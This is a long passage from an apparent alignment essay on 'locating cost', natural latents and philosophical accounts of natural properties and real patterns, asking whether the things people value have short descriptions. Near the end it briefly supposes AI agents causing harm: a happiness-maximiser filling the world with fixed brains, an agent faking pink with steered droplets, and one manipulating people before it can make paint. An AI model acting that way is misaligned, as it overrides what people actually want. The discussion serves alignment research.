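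A score can also miss information held in a program's bookkeeping. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a program that stores a long list of strings. Adding an extra bit to several items marks them, and their positions in the list can then convey information that the score doesn't count. The paper proposes counting the data needed to manage the list, such as the length of every item, as part of the main program. Locating cost needs the same care, because a world model that stores its contents in a convenient order can contain part of the locator.

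### A version of natural latents that counts program length

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the natural latent conditions using program length instead of probability. It treats the parts of the world as particular strings of data. A latent is redundant if, for each string, the latent and some further details form a nearly shortest program for that string. It is a mediator if the latent and separate details for each string form a nearly shortest program for all the strings together. If two latents meet both conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other.

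The result for the hidden bit is very different in this version. Suppose we record 1,000 runs of the machine and put all the X₁ values in one string and all the X₂ values in another. Writing out the first string takes 20,000 bits. A program that starts from the 1,000 hidden bits needs only 19 more bits for each value, but it also needs the table, which makes it about a million bits too long, so the hidden bits fail the redundancy condition. With a trillion runs, the error would still be about a million bits, but that would be tiny compared with the trillion bits the strings share.

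The restated conditions also imply that a natural latent has a short decoder. Given any string, a short program can find a nearly shortest program for it by running all programs of the right length until one prints the string. If a latent is part of such a program, extracting it from the string takes few bits, up to the size of the errors, though the search would take far too long to run. Finding the strings in the world takes additional bits, and the conditions don't limit how many.

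A reviewer pointed out that the post contains no rigorous example of such a latent, and suggested constructing one by running a single complicated program on many long random inputs. The program should be a natural latent over the outputs, because it is what they have in common.

### What the agent already has

Locating the hidden bit takes a million bits or a few hundred, depending on what the program can use as input. Every locating cost depends on the input in this way. It is usually written K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. Changing the programming language alters K(x|y) by at most a constant, but changing y can alter it by any amount.

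An agent that knows only physics can specify "electron" in a few bits but may need thousands for "strawberry". If it has also learned a list of 50,000 concepts that includes both, picking either one takes about 16 bits, so "electron" loses its advantage. If the agent has a large collection of human speech and writing, it can give shorter codes to the things people mention more often. A concept that accounts for one mention in a thousand gets about 10 bits, and one that accounts for one in a million gets about 20.

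In this last case, the prior would favour the things people talk about, including many they care about, because the data already contains human interests. A good match between short pointers and human values would then be evidence that the data is informative, but little evidence about whether physics itself gives valued things short pointers.

Hu uses everyday communication to show how much shared knowledge matters. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker who both know about horses need only one line in a dictionary to match their words. To explain a horse to people who have never seen one, a speaker has to describe its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. A few examples or typical features are usually enough to explain an avocado, even to someone who has never seen one. In Hu's theory, the speaker sends a small seed and the listener reconstructs the rest of the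 concept, so the listener does more work when the speaker sends fewer bits.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* makes the same point with a story about Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that give more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. One of them, in a foreign bar, points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, might classify drinks by alcohol content while the customer classifies them by colour, so a customer who wanted a blue drink could get a pink one.

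The post gives conditions under which this doesn't happen. Suppose there are eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have a natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 have another, and drinks 6 and 8 have a third, while drinks in different groups share no information. Then only one grouping satisfies the conditions, so the customer and the bartender will both find it. The post acknowledges that a given set of things may have no natural latents. The main reason it gives for expecting such simple groups in a complicated world is that both inductors condition on a lot of background knowledge.

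Two agents should condition only on knowledge that each expects the other to have. This could be difficult for a person and a very capable AI. If the AI knows physics or chemistry that no person does, some categories that nobody else would consider will be easy for it to locate. The reviewer added that the theory leaves out values, which also shape real categories because people make finer distinctions among features that affect their decisions.

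### Do short descriptions of the world contain human concepts?

If the shortest description of the world were organised into familiar concepts, an agent could point to them with little extra description and without any data about humans. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, argues that it would be. People understand complicated things in chunks, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. Science works this way too, so Ruthenis concludes that the universe really has this layered structure.

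Ruthenis then argues that if several low-level variables share information, a short description stores it once, in a higher-level variable. Applying this at every level produces a hierarchy in which no bit appears twice. Ruthenis therefore expects a powerful enough compression program, run on varied data about the world, to produce a well-organised world model.

To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already understand, such as Python. The shortest description might first define a better language of its own, but that definition would have to be written in Python. Using a neural network to define the language would make the description long, because every parameter adds to the length. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, each of which a person could follow.

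A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, a later post in the series, objected that if the basic laws are very simple, the laws and the initial conditions are enough to generate the entire history. Adding descriptions of cells, organisms or markets would only make the program longer. Ruthenis first replied that these higher levels could help compress the initial conditions, but then conceded that this wasn't enough. A history with one simple moment that is chaotic ever after would have just as short a description.

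Ruthenis and the commenter both considered whether noise could save the argument. If random events keep changing the world, the laws and initial conditions no longer determine the history, and high-level structures that survive the noise, such as organisms, might help describe it. But for someone who knows the exact probabilities, mentioning these structures would rarely shorten the full description much. If the laws give a history probability p, a code based on the laws alone describes it in about −log₂ p further bits. Any other code can beat this by 30 bits only for a set of histories with a total probability of about one in a billion.

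Ruthenis also replies that predicting a chaotic system further ahead requires more digits of its initial state, so simulating a long history requires a very long starting description. Facts about the distant future might then be a short way to specify those digits, because many details had to be exactly right for a particular organism to exist. The commenter found this possible but weird. If the digits are random, the limit on other codes applies to them too, and if a short rule generates them, that rule describes them better than any organism does. Ruthenis's argument works only if the digits are neither random nor simple, and it isn't clear why the universe would have such digits.

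The argument is much stronger for an agent with limited resources. Nobody can simulate the universe from its beginning to predict whether a dog will bark, and an agent with little memory or data benefits a lot from using the concept of a dog. The commenter suggested that limiting the program's memory might favour descriptions with several levels. *An Introduction to Modular Induction* adds that how useful such summaries are depends on a world's laws. Temperature and pressure work well in our physics, but not in cellular automata like the Game of Life, which have too few conservation laws. Toy worlds made of cells may therefore make natural abstraction look less useful than it is.

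Another reader doubted that a powerful world model could be readable, citing Shane Legg's theorem that more capable predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is also too complex to hold in one's head, yet people can find what they need in it. This is a fair answer about readability, but locating cost raises a different problem. An exact and complete physics simulation doesn't need high-level concepts. If an agent had one as its world model, its pointers would have to build those concepts from physics, unless the agent had also learned them from limited data.

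### Too many natural latents

An agent that found every natural latent would still have to decide which ones mattered. A million cells have about 550 billion pairs, and any pair whose states always match has an exact natural latent. A reader of *Research Agenda* made a similar point about knowledge in general. Someone who cared about wrinkly shirts could study the mathematics of the wrinkles, or whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases, without running out of questions. The reader thought only an agent that wants something can decide which questions to study.

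A critic of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a 2024 post by Wentworth and Lorell, accepted that natural latents exist but complained that there are far too many. The critic argued that realistic agents would have them at every level of detail, most about things as obscure as a minor species of microbe, and that the theory doesn't pick out the few that matter.

The reply was that some latents extend over much more of the world than others. The features that cats share are present wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome is present only in that cat's cells. An agent should therefore expect the shared features to be more relevant, unless it has more specific information, such as that it lives near a particular cat.

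This gives a ranking, but it is close to the one locating cost already gave. If there are 500 million cats, 500 million times as many bodies record their common features as record one cat's genome. At one bit per doubling, this is a difference of about 29 bits. The ranking therefore has the same bias towards size, and would put the temperature of the cosmic microwave background above anything about cats. The critic also gave the example of a mouse. The current location of one particular cat matters most to the mouse, which has to avoid that cat every time. The exception for nearby things fixes this, but it uses information about the mouse.

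A stricter limit on the errors would reduce the number of latents but would not show which of the remaining ones matter. Hu considers ways of splitting a string A into two parts, B and C, so that any two of the three determine the third. The excess information, K(B) + K(C) − K(A), measures how much information the split repeats or adds. Only finitely many splits have a low excess, but the upper bound on their number doubles with every extra bit allowed. With a tolerance of 30 bits, there could be a billion or more.

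### Eight cases compared

The table applies the criteria to eight cases. The electron and the species are kinds, while the atom, star and cup are individual things. The physics-only figures for individual things count the bits needed to give coordinates in the observable universe at a known moment. They leave out the code that finds an object's edges. The figures for human concepts count 16 bits to pick a concept from the list of 50,000, plus an index when the target is one thing among many. The indexes are based on 20 billion cups, a similar number of gas containers and 10²⁵ atoms in a cup. The scattered set is the one from the toy world. The figures for the hidden bit are for an agent that has already found X₁ and X₂ but has no access to the machine.

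The electron is a special case for natural latents. All electrons have the same charge and mass, so an agent that doesn't know these values can learn them from any group of electrons. But if the agent's physics already fixes them, the latent contains no information.

When the agent starts with physics alone, the electron has the lowest locating cost. The hidden bit has the highest of the known locating costs, though it is the only exact natural latent. The cup and the species do well on both locating cost and natural latents only when the agent already has human concepts.

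| Case | Bits to locate with physics alone | Bits to locate with human concepts | Natural latent | Records | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, as a kind | A few | 16 | Yes, but empty once physics fixes its properties | Every electron | Yes |
| Single atom in a cup | About 367 | About 150 | Weak | Very few | Usually |
| Typical star | About 178 | About 91 | Approximate | Vast numbers, in its light | Yes |
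| Cup | About 280 | About 50 | Approximate | Many, in reflected light | Yes |
| Scattered set | About 11,700 | About 11,700 | Empty | None of the set as a whole | No |
| Temperature of a litre of gas | About 278, plus an averaging routine | About 66 | Approximate | Every chunk of the gas | While sealed |
| Species | Unknown, probably thousands or more | 16 | Approximate, over large groups | Every large group of members | Yes, with slow changes |
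| Hidden bit | About 1,050,000 | About 1,050,000 | Exact | Two | Only if something stores it |

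## Philosophical accounts of natural properties and real patterns

Like an agent searching for natural latents, philosophers who ask what words mean face too many candidates, since a word could stand for any collection of things, however arbitrary. The best-known awkward candidate is "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a fixed future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who expects all emeralds to be grue expects the ones dug up after that date to be blue.

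Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but this depends on the language. Suppose "bleen" has the same definition with the two colours swapped. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention the date. In English, picking one day in the next hundred years takes about 15 bits, so the locating-cost prior gives grue less than a thirty-thousandth of green's weight. In the other language, green is at the same disadvantage. Looking at more emeralds before the date won't decide between "green" and "grue", because they all fit both words.

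### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam extended the difficulty to a whole language. *Putnam's Paradox* (David Lewis, 1984) reconstructs his argument from an ordinary way of introducing a name. A detective says that Jack the Ripper is whoever committed certain murders, and the name then refers to that person, provided that the detective's other words already refer to something. If people tried to fix every word in the language this way at once, no words would already have a reference that could anchor the rest. The only constraint on what the words refer to would be that the whole theory comes out true, and far too many interpretations would satisfy it.

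Suppose a kitchen contains 100 objects, including three strawberries, each on its own plate. Shuffle the objects in any way, and let "strawberry" refer to whatever took the strawberries' places, "plate" to whatever took the plates' places, and "on" to the matching relation. Every sentence that was true before is still true, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to shuffle the objects. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. Lewis found this incredible, and concluded that something besides the truth of our theories must limit what words refer to.

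Putnam objected that stating any limit on interpretation only adds more sentences, which need interpreting like the rest. Lewis replied that an interpretation must conform to the limit itself, not merely make sentences about the limit true. Similarly, writing a description of locating cost into an agent's world model would not make the agent's search for candidates follow that rule.

### Natural properties

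Lewis looked for the limit on interpretation in the things that words refer to. Most collections are miscellaneous, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences, which makes them more eligible to be what a word means. Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis ranked silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue things, all far above utterly miscellaneous classes. He also described an object consisting of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. It is a poor candidate but a possible one, since he had just referred to it. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making the theory true. Philosophers call this idea reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words.

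The perfectly natural properties, which may include mass and charge, are at the top of the ranking. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which Lewis would rank far above the artificial property of either having that charge or belonging to a spoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis held that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.

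Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) explains why the choice of starting vocabulary matters. Lewis wanted to define laws of nature as the regularities in the true system that best combines simplicity with information. But for any system S, someone could introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. The single axiom "everything is F" would then have all the content of S, however complicated S was. Lewis prevented this by requiring the axioms to use only words for perfectly natural properties.

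The same trick works on locating cost, because a programming language could have a one-bit instruction that returns a particular strawberry. A translator from that language into an ordinary one would have to contain the long program that finds the strawberry. Lewis thought that physicists discover natural properties and laws together. If so, the variables of the best physics provide a principled vocabulary, and an agent with an accurate physics simulation already has most of it. Someone still has to decide how definitions may combine the basic terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, this choice also affects the ranking.

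### Comparing naturalness with locating cost

The two measures are alike in form, though Lewis never gave an exact rate for trading naturalness against fit.

| | Lewis's naturalness | Locating-cost prior |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Words for perfectly natural properties | A world model and a programming language |
| What it measures | Length of the shortest definition | Length of the shortest locator and decoder |
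| What it ranks | Mainly properties and classes | Individuals, kinds and quantities |
| Penalty for length | No fixed rate | Each extra bit halves the weight |

Measuring in bits lets us calculate the balance between length and fit. Suppose an owner labels 1,000 objects as strawberries or not. One candidate has a locating cost of 1,000 bits and matches every label, while another has a locating cost of 970 bits but disagrees with two labels. Specifying which two takes about 19 bits, so the second candidate's total is still shorter by 11 bits. With five disagreements, the corrections take about 43 bits, and the first candidate is shorter by 13. A simpler candidate can therefore be the shorter one overall despite a few counterexamples, which helps if the owner mislabeled those objects but does harm if they were the cases that mattered.

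### Long definitions and wrong interpretations

Reference magnetism works only if the ordinary meanings of words have shorter definitions than rivals that fit equally well. This is doubtful for everyday kinds. Wooden, steel and inflatable chairs have no molecular structure in common, so a definition of "chair" in terms of mass and charge would have to list materials and shapes or explain what chairs are for. Explaining their purpose would require defining a person sitting, and therefore a person. By comparison, "within a metre of a gold atom" has a very short definition. This alone doesn't refute Lewis, because nobody's remarks about chairs would come out true if they were about places near gold atoms.

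Definition length also handles the shuffled kitchen well. A definition of the new meaning of "strawberry" normally has to define strawberries and then describe the shuffle. Even if the shuffle only swaps one strawberry with one plate, the definition also has to include the addresses of both.

J. R. G. Williams, who sets out the minimal-length measure in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, found a rival interpretation that takes a language to be about numbers and doesn't contain the ordinary definitions. By a standard theorem of logic, any consistent theory in a suitable formal language has a true interpretation whose objects are all numbers. A fixed recipe defines this interpretation from the theory's axioms, so the length of the definition depends on the theory, not on how complicated strawberries are.

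Suppose someone's theory takes a million bits to state and uses 1,000 everyday words, each with a physical definition of 10,000 bits. If those definitions have nothing in common, the physical interpretation takes about ten million bits, while the numerical one takes little more than a million. Both make the theory true, but the numerical one is shorter, so "strawberry" would refer to a set of numbers. Williams's result holds only if the world is complicated enough, and the language simple enough, for the numerical interpretation to be shorter.

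The locating-cost prior has some protection against this rival because it counts only programs, and for some theories no program can carry out the recipe. It also requires the locator to find something in the physical world, but this gives weaker protection because points spaced along a line could stand in for the numbers.

### What Lewis held

Scholars disagree about whether reference magnetism was Lewis's view. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, argues that Putnam's paradox concerns whether whole sentences are true, and that Lewis didn't identify the semantic values of words with the things they refer to. Those values are complicated set-theoretic constructions, so there is little reason to expect them to be natural. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes a position between Schwarz's and the usual reading. He points out that Lewis adopted natural properties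 only in 1983, after he had worked out most of the main parts of his philosophy.

*Putnam's Paradox* gives some support to these doubts. In it, Lewis writes that he is discussing language on Putnam's terms and would rather start with people's beliefs and desires, as he did in *New Work*. There, naturalness helps to determine what someone wants. A sensible interpreter attributes to people a basic desire for a long life, even though the same behaviour might fit a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. This use of naturalness is closer to the pointers problem than reference magnetism is, because it directly concerns what people value.

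### Naturalness without definition length

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theodore Sider is optimistic that everyday properties have finite definitions. Such definitions would keep these properties in the ranking, but they can still be longer than Williams's numerical one. Other replies change how the ranking works.

Williams considers several such changes. One is to let some larger-scale properties count as natural in their own right, so that the definition of a chair doesn't have to begin with charge. Another is to treat "more natural than" as a basic comparison and stop measuring the length of definitions. A third is to let eligibility depend on the interpreters' concepts. In *Crash Course on Naturalness*, Sider (2024) discusses two options, treating naturalness as undefinable or defining it through the laws of nature. Lewis couldn't take the second without circularity,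 because he had used natural properties to define laws.

Adding larger-scale properties is like giving the agent the list of 50,000 human concepts. "Strawberry" then has a low locating cost, but only because the list already contained it. Relying on the interpreters' concepts also brings in information about people. A basic comparison of naturalness has no equivalent in locating cost, because it doesn't give a number of bits.

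Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Natural Properties*, list separately two ideas that are easy to confuse: that more natural properties have simpler definitions, and that they make for greater similarity among the things that have them. A property can meet either condition without the other. Being within a metre of a gold atom is simple to define, but places with that property may have nothing else in common. Strawberries resemble one another in taste, chemistry and growth, even though "strawberry" is hard to define from physics. Similarity is also closer to what makes a concept useful, because an agent that has examined some strawberries can predict a lot about the next one.

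The vocabulary would also matter for moral properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that some philosophers who believe in irreducible moral facts may count goodness as perfectly natural. Goodness would then have the shortest possible definition, but an agent that knew only physics would have no word for it.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) started with prediction instead of definitions. He asked whether beliefs exist, given that talk about them predicts behaviour well but may not match separate structures in the brain. He began with a simpler case, a printed image of ten rows of ninety dots that form five black bars, with some dots wrong. Listing the colour of every dot, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. He counts a pattern as real if it allows any description of the data shorter than the bit map, even one that nobody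 has found.

The description can give the rule for the bars and then specify which dots break it. The figures below come from counting the possible sets of rule-breaking dots.

| Share of dots that are wrong | Number of wrong dots | Bits to specify which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 70 |
| 10% | 90 | 418 |
| 25% | 225 | 725 |
| 50% | 450 | 895 |

Stating how many dots are wrong takes about 10 more bits, and the rule for the bars takes a few more. So when half the dots are wrong, the total is slightly more than 900 bits, and the bars no longer count as a real pattern. When a quarter are wrong, the description is still shorter than the bit map. For many purposes, people don't need the exceptions and can describe the image as bars with 25% noise.

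Two observers can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on plain bars and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated rule that predicts much of what Jones treats as noise. Both make money. If Jones is wrong about a third of the 900 dots in the data and Brown about 5%, Brown's corrections take about 570 fewer bits. Brown's rule and corrections together are therefore shorter than Jones's unless Brown's rule is at least 570 bits longer. But Dennett counts both patterns as real regardless of which description is shorter, because Jones's rule takes less work and might earn just as much.

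Dennett thinks this also happens when people interpret one another. He imagines two interpreters who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if one turns out to be right, the other can treat their own wrong prediction as noise, as both have done with smaller mistakes. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs are really hers. If so, an agent could compress a person's behaviour in two equally good ways and get different accounts of what the person wants.

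### Gliders and a chess machine

Gliders in the Game of Life, which ARC's scientists inferred from a correlation, are real patterns by Dennett's test. A bit map of a single glider crossing an otherwise empty 100-by-100 grid for 100 steps takes a million bits. Once "glider" is defined, the glider's starting square, direction and stage of movement take about 17 bits to specify. An observer can then predict where the glider will go without calculating any cells, unless it runs into something.

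One can also build a computer in the Game of Life, using around 10¹³ cells, that plays chess against itself. Someone who recognises the machine can predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. This saves a lot of computation, but it need not save any bits, because the starting grid and the rule already describe the entire history. Dennett's claim that high-level models are compressed versions of low-level data is therefore too simple. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises the same problem, based on how data scientists work.

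Philosophers have also proposed that a physical system should count as having a pattern when a short program can interpret it that way. This brings real patterns much closer to locating cost, since the interpreting program is essentially a decoder. Like Finney's view, the proposal would imply that the vat of water isn't thinking.

### Ladyman and Ross on projectibility and locators

In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross applied Dennett's idea to everything science describes, including electrons. Unlike Lewis, they don't assume there is a fundamental level from which to define everything else. Suñé and Martínez set out Ladyman and Ross's definition in *Real patterns and indispensability*. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning it supports calculations about cases nobody has observed, as the law of gravity does for the future positions of planets. It must also help to encode some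 data more efficiently than the bit map does, and a more efficient real pattern must not make it unnecessary. Ladyman and Ross measure efficiency by logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to produce its output, so computing effort matters in their version.

Ladyman and Ross also distinguish having an address from being real, so for them a low locating cost can't make something real. A locator gives the address of something that an observer could examine, but if nothing projectible is attached to that address, they call it a "mere pattern". For example, cell 0 at step 0 in the toy world is easy to locate but may hold only an isolated coin toss.

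Suñé and Martínez show that the definition, restated using program length, counts patterns padded with noise as real. They take three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each, and write the whole sequence twice to make a dataset D of 1,200 megabytes. No program much shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce D. A₁ is a real pattern because it helps to describe D. But A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated noise also counts as one, because it helps just as much and is still shorter than 600 megabytes.

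Their repair compares patterns directly. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is a simpler pattern P such that

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P)

This means that once a program has P, adding Q doesn't shorten the description of D. The padded string is dispensable because A₁ can take its place. A pattern is real if it helps to describe some dataset and is not dispensable for it. This definition excludes the padded string but still counts a great many patterns as real. Suñé and Martínez acknowledge that one can probably make any string real by constructing a suitable dataset, such as two copies of that string.

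In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that no test of this kind can work, because any data set is the sum of any pattern you like and a remainder. Oceanographers find several patterns in the height of the sea. The surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth spins. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven. Relative to each pattern, the others are noise. McAllister adds that changing some unrelated causes could make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a real one. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

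This conclusion seems too strong. If someone subtracts 900 random dots from Dennett's image, the remainder still takes about 900 bits to describe, so the random pattern saves nothing. Most arbitrary patterns fail in this way, and no one has to choose a noise threshold to exclude them. But McAllister is right that a pattern can save bits in one dataset by accident.

In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that scientists guard against such accidents by using different kinds of evidence. Not all scientists accepted atoms until independent methods in chemistry and physics agreed. Gliders lack this support because the grid is the only evidence for them. A strawberry has plenty, since people can see, weigh and taste it. But this variety hardly lowers the strawberry's locating cost, as with the different records of the coin toss.

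### Short definitions and useful compression

Lewis's measure supports the part of the claim about locating things with little information. Some things have short definitions in terms of physics, but they are mostly things like electrons and fields. The real patterns account supports the part about good concepts, because it explains how "strawberry" can match something in the world even if its definition is very long.

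Dennett's test weighs the bits a concept saves against the bits needed to define it, while the locating-cost prior counts only the definition. Suppose that defining "strawberry" from physics takes 10,000 bits, and that using the concept saves an average of one bit in each of a million observations. The concept passes Dennett's test because it saves 990,000 bits overall, but the locating-cost prior gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Similarly, the two tables behind the hidden bit take about 2.1 million bits to describe, and knowing them saves one bit per run. The hidden bit therefore becomes a real pattern after about 2.1 million runs, but its locating cost for an agent with only physics never falls.

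A designer could combine the two measures by first having the agent learn the concepts that best compress its observations, then measuring locating cost in a language that includes those concepts. "Strawberry" would then have a short code, but so would "mould", "plate" and every other concept that helps with prediction, whether or not anyone valued the thing it described.

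## Whether the things people value have short descriptions

A list of useful concepts doesn't single out the ones people value, but everything people value might still be easy to locate. That would give hardly any support to the separate claim that whatever is easy to locate is valuable. Suppose a person values 1,000 things, and a program of at most 40 bits can locate each of them. There are about 2.2 trillion programs that short. Even if only one in a thousand locates something that no other program does, the programs locate over two billion things, and the person values at most one in two million of them. An agent that knew only that a short program could locate something would have almost no reason to protect it.

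The first claim still matters for the weak form of the proposal, which works only if the valued candidate takes fewer bits than the others that fit the examples. If valued things usually took more bits, the rule would tend to pick the wrong candidate whenever more than one fit the examples.

### How long a description of human values might be

Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that the things people value have no short description. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. It argues that the list can't be reduced to happiness, even though people with a little more freedom are often a little happier. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for the most efficient way to produce it, and might fill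 the world with brains that were fixed at maximum happiness and had no freedom.

Arbital adds a counting argument. Only about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes, so we should be suspicious of any neat principle that is supposed to cover everything on the list. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the count applies to strings chosen at random, whereas human values come from evolution and upbringing, which may have left patterns in them.

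The online post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives rough estimates. Its low estimate for looking after people is 10⁸ bytes, or about twenty thick books, because zookeepers can keep most animals alive with that much knowledge. Its high estimate is up to 10¹² bytes, based on a hundred books on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology. The post also suggests that an agent with unlimited computing power could simulate human societies from about 10¹⁰ bytes, mostly the genomes of humans and their crops, and study what the simulated people wanted.

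These figures are not locating costs, because most of a medical textbook consists of facts about bodies, which an agent with an accurate world model already has. If the model is a complete physics simulation, it also contains the people. Locating a person-sized region at a known moment takes about 272 bits, so the pointer could be that address plus a decoder that reads the person's wants from their brain. This is consistent with Arbital's thesis, which rules out short lists of what is good but not indirect instructions such as "find out what these people want".

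But the decoder may be very long, and a short one is likely to be wrong. When a man on a diet eats a slice of cake, he may want the cake more than he wants to lose weight, or he may want to lose weight more but have given in to temptation. Distinguishing the two requires a model of how people make mistakes. A decoder that assumes people always do exactly what they want can leave that model out, so it is shorter and gets more weight, and it still fits everything the man does. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for working out people's true values from observations of them.

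Leaving something out of the description could also be disastrous. Arbital imagines an AI that has 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to define a good life, but lacks the part requiring somebody to be conscious to experience it. The result might have no value. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* doubts that every part is so important. In an aeroplane, for example, some faults cause a crash, but most faults in the seats or the galley don't. This seems right, but locating cost doesn't distinguish important bits from unimportant ones. The definition without consciousness is shorter, so the prior favours it unless the examples include something unconscious that otherwise looks like a good life.

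### The case that people value what they can understand

Even if a full account of human values is long, each thing people value might have a short pointer. Wentworth thinks that the things people care about are mostly natural abstractions, meaning summaries that many different learners would arrive at. He is less sure whether human values themselves are. In *Alignment By Default*, he points out that trees, like human values, are a messy product of evolution, yet "tree" is still a good concept. He expects people to have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. The values would then be part of the information in the concept "human", which an agent would learn anyway to predict people.

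Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. If so, a rough pointer is enough to identify one, because no other abstraction is close enough to be confused with it. For example, two people's concepts of snow won't differ by some tiny amount, even if their dictionary definitions do, though someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept and skiers may divide it into several kinds.

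His evidence is again that people need few examples to learn a word. Ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 1,024 possible meanings, so a learner who needs only ten can't have started with many more serious candidates than that.

This is good evidence that people can point things out to one another, but weaker evidence about an agent that starts from physics, because the learner in these cases has the same kind of brain as the speaker. Discreteness is also doubtful for continuous quantities, such as the bias of a coin, because any division into bands is partly arbitrary. One reader of Wentworth's work found the idea of natural abstractions more plausible for trees than for justice, since ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental history.

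In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, the pseudonymous writer Q Home (2025) argues that people by default care only about variables they could, at least in principle, easily optimise or comprehend. Our ancestors couldn't have come to care about something they had no way to notice or affect, and new values grow out of old ones. So the behaviour of the things people care about can't be arbitrarily complicated, though the laws of physics might be.

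Q Home suggests measuring how easy things are to comprehend through simple properties of what people perceive. A green ball is easier to follow if it moves slowly and smoothly, doesn't jump from place to place and has few parts. An agent could then rank all variables by how well they fit such properties. With a diamond, people are most likely to care about the stone or its image, then one of its atoms, then the photons bouncing off the stone, and least likely to care about quantum entanglement between its atoms and other objects.

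This ranking partly agrees with locating cost. A one-carat diamond takes about 75 fewer bits to locate by coordinates than one of its atoms. But "every photon" takes only a few bits to describe in the language of physics, and photons are near the bottom of Q Home's list. Q Home says that the proposed measure differs from program length, so an argument that people value comprehensible things doesn't show that those things have short descriptions in physics.

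The principle also gives only a limit on what people value, since people can comprehend gravel without caring about it. Q Home intends a more modest use, which is to stop an AI from accidentally interfering with human values. An AI asked to make some cars pink could use paint, but it shouldn't steer individual water droplets to create an illusion of pink, because the droplets are much harder to comprehend.

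### Friendship, food and paint

TsviBT, a commenter on the post, objected that many values are about things people never fully understand. A friend is another mind that can always surprise you, which is part of what makes friendship worthwhile. Fun also depends on encountering something new. On this view, values are provisional, and nobody can fully work out what they refer to.

Q Home replied that people form preferences only about the comprehensible properties of such things. Someone can want a random-number generator to keep its present algorithm without understanding how it works, although wanting it to be in a particular state requires that understanding. Caring about a friend would be like wanting the generator to keep its algorithm.

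The reply shows that a pointer, such as "that woman there", can be much shorter than a full description of the thing it points to. But keeping her as she is now would be a poor way to care about her, because people change over the years, and a good friend wants some of those changes and dreads others. A pointer that distinguishes growing up from brainwashing must include much more than an instruction to preserve the current algorithm.

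TsviBT's deeper worry is that a very capable AI will use ideas no human has, so values must survive a complete change of concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about mediators helps somewhat, because it also applies when a new theory replaces an old one that predicted the same parts of the world correctly. The new theory's mediators determine the old theory's natural latents, so a value about one of those latents still has something to refer to. The theorem helps less with friendship, because a natural latent contains only what several parts of the world have in common, and the surprising things about a friend may appear in only one part.

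David Manheim gave the example of delicious food. For thousands of years, people improved their cooking without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain responds to it. Q Home answered that wanting a good taste is different from wanting the chemicals that cause it, and that the brain's tasting machinery can count as part of a person's ability to comprehend. This answer preserves the principle but makes it almost true by definition, because anything people can judge now counts as comprehensible. It also means that comprehensible things may not have short descriptions. As Q Home grants, feelings can be orders of magnitude more complex than explicit reasoning, and a decoder for "delicious" may have to reproduce them. Manheim added that we learn little about distant foods by judging the ones we can reach, and that simple extrapolations get worse the further they go.

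Charlie Steiner pointed out that Q Home's measure, like locating cost, depends on the language, so something could be simple for an AI and complicated for a human. Q Home replied that many scales would work, as long as they start from properties people definitely find easy. Steiner also doubted that paint is easy. Pink paint is available because a large chemical industry makes it, and an agent starting with nothing might learn to manipulate people before it could make any. If "easy" includes whatever technology is available, the agent will switch from paint to holograms as soon as holograms are easy to make.

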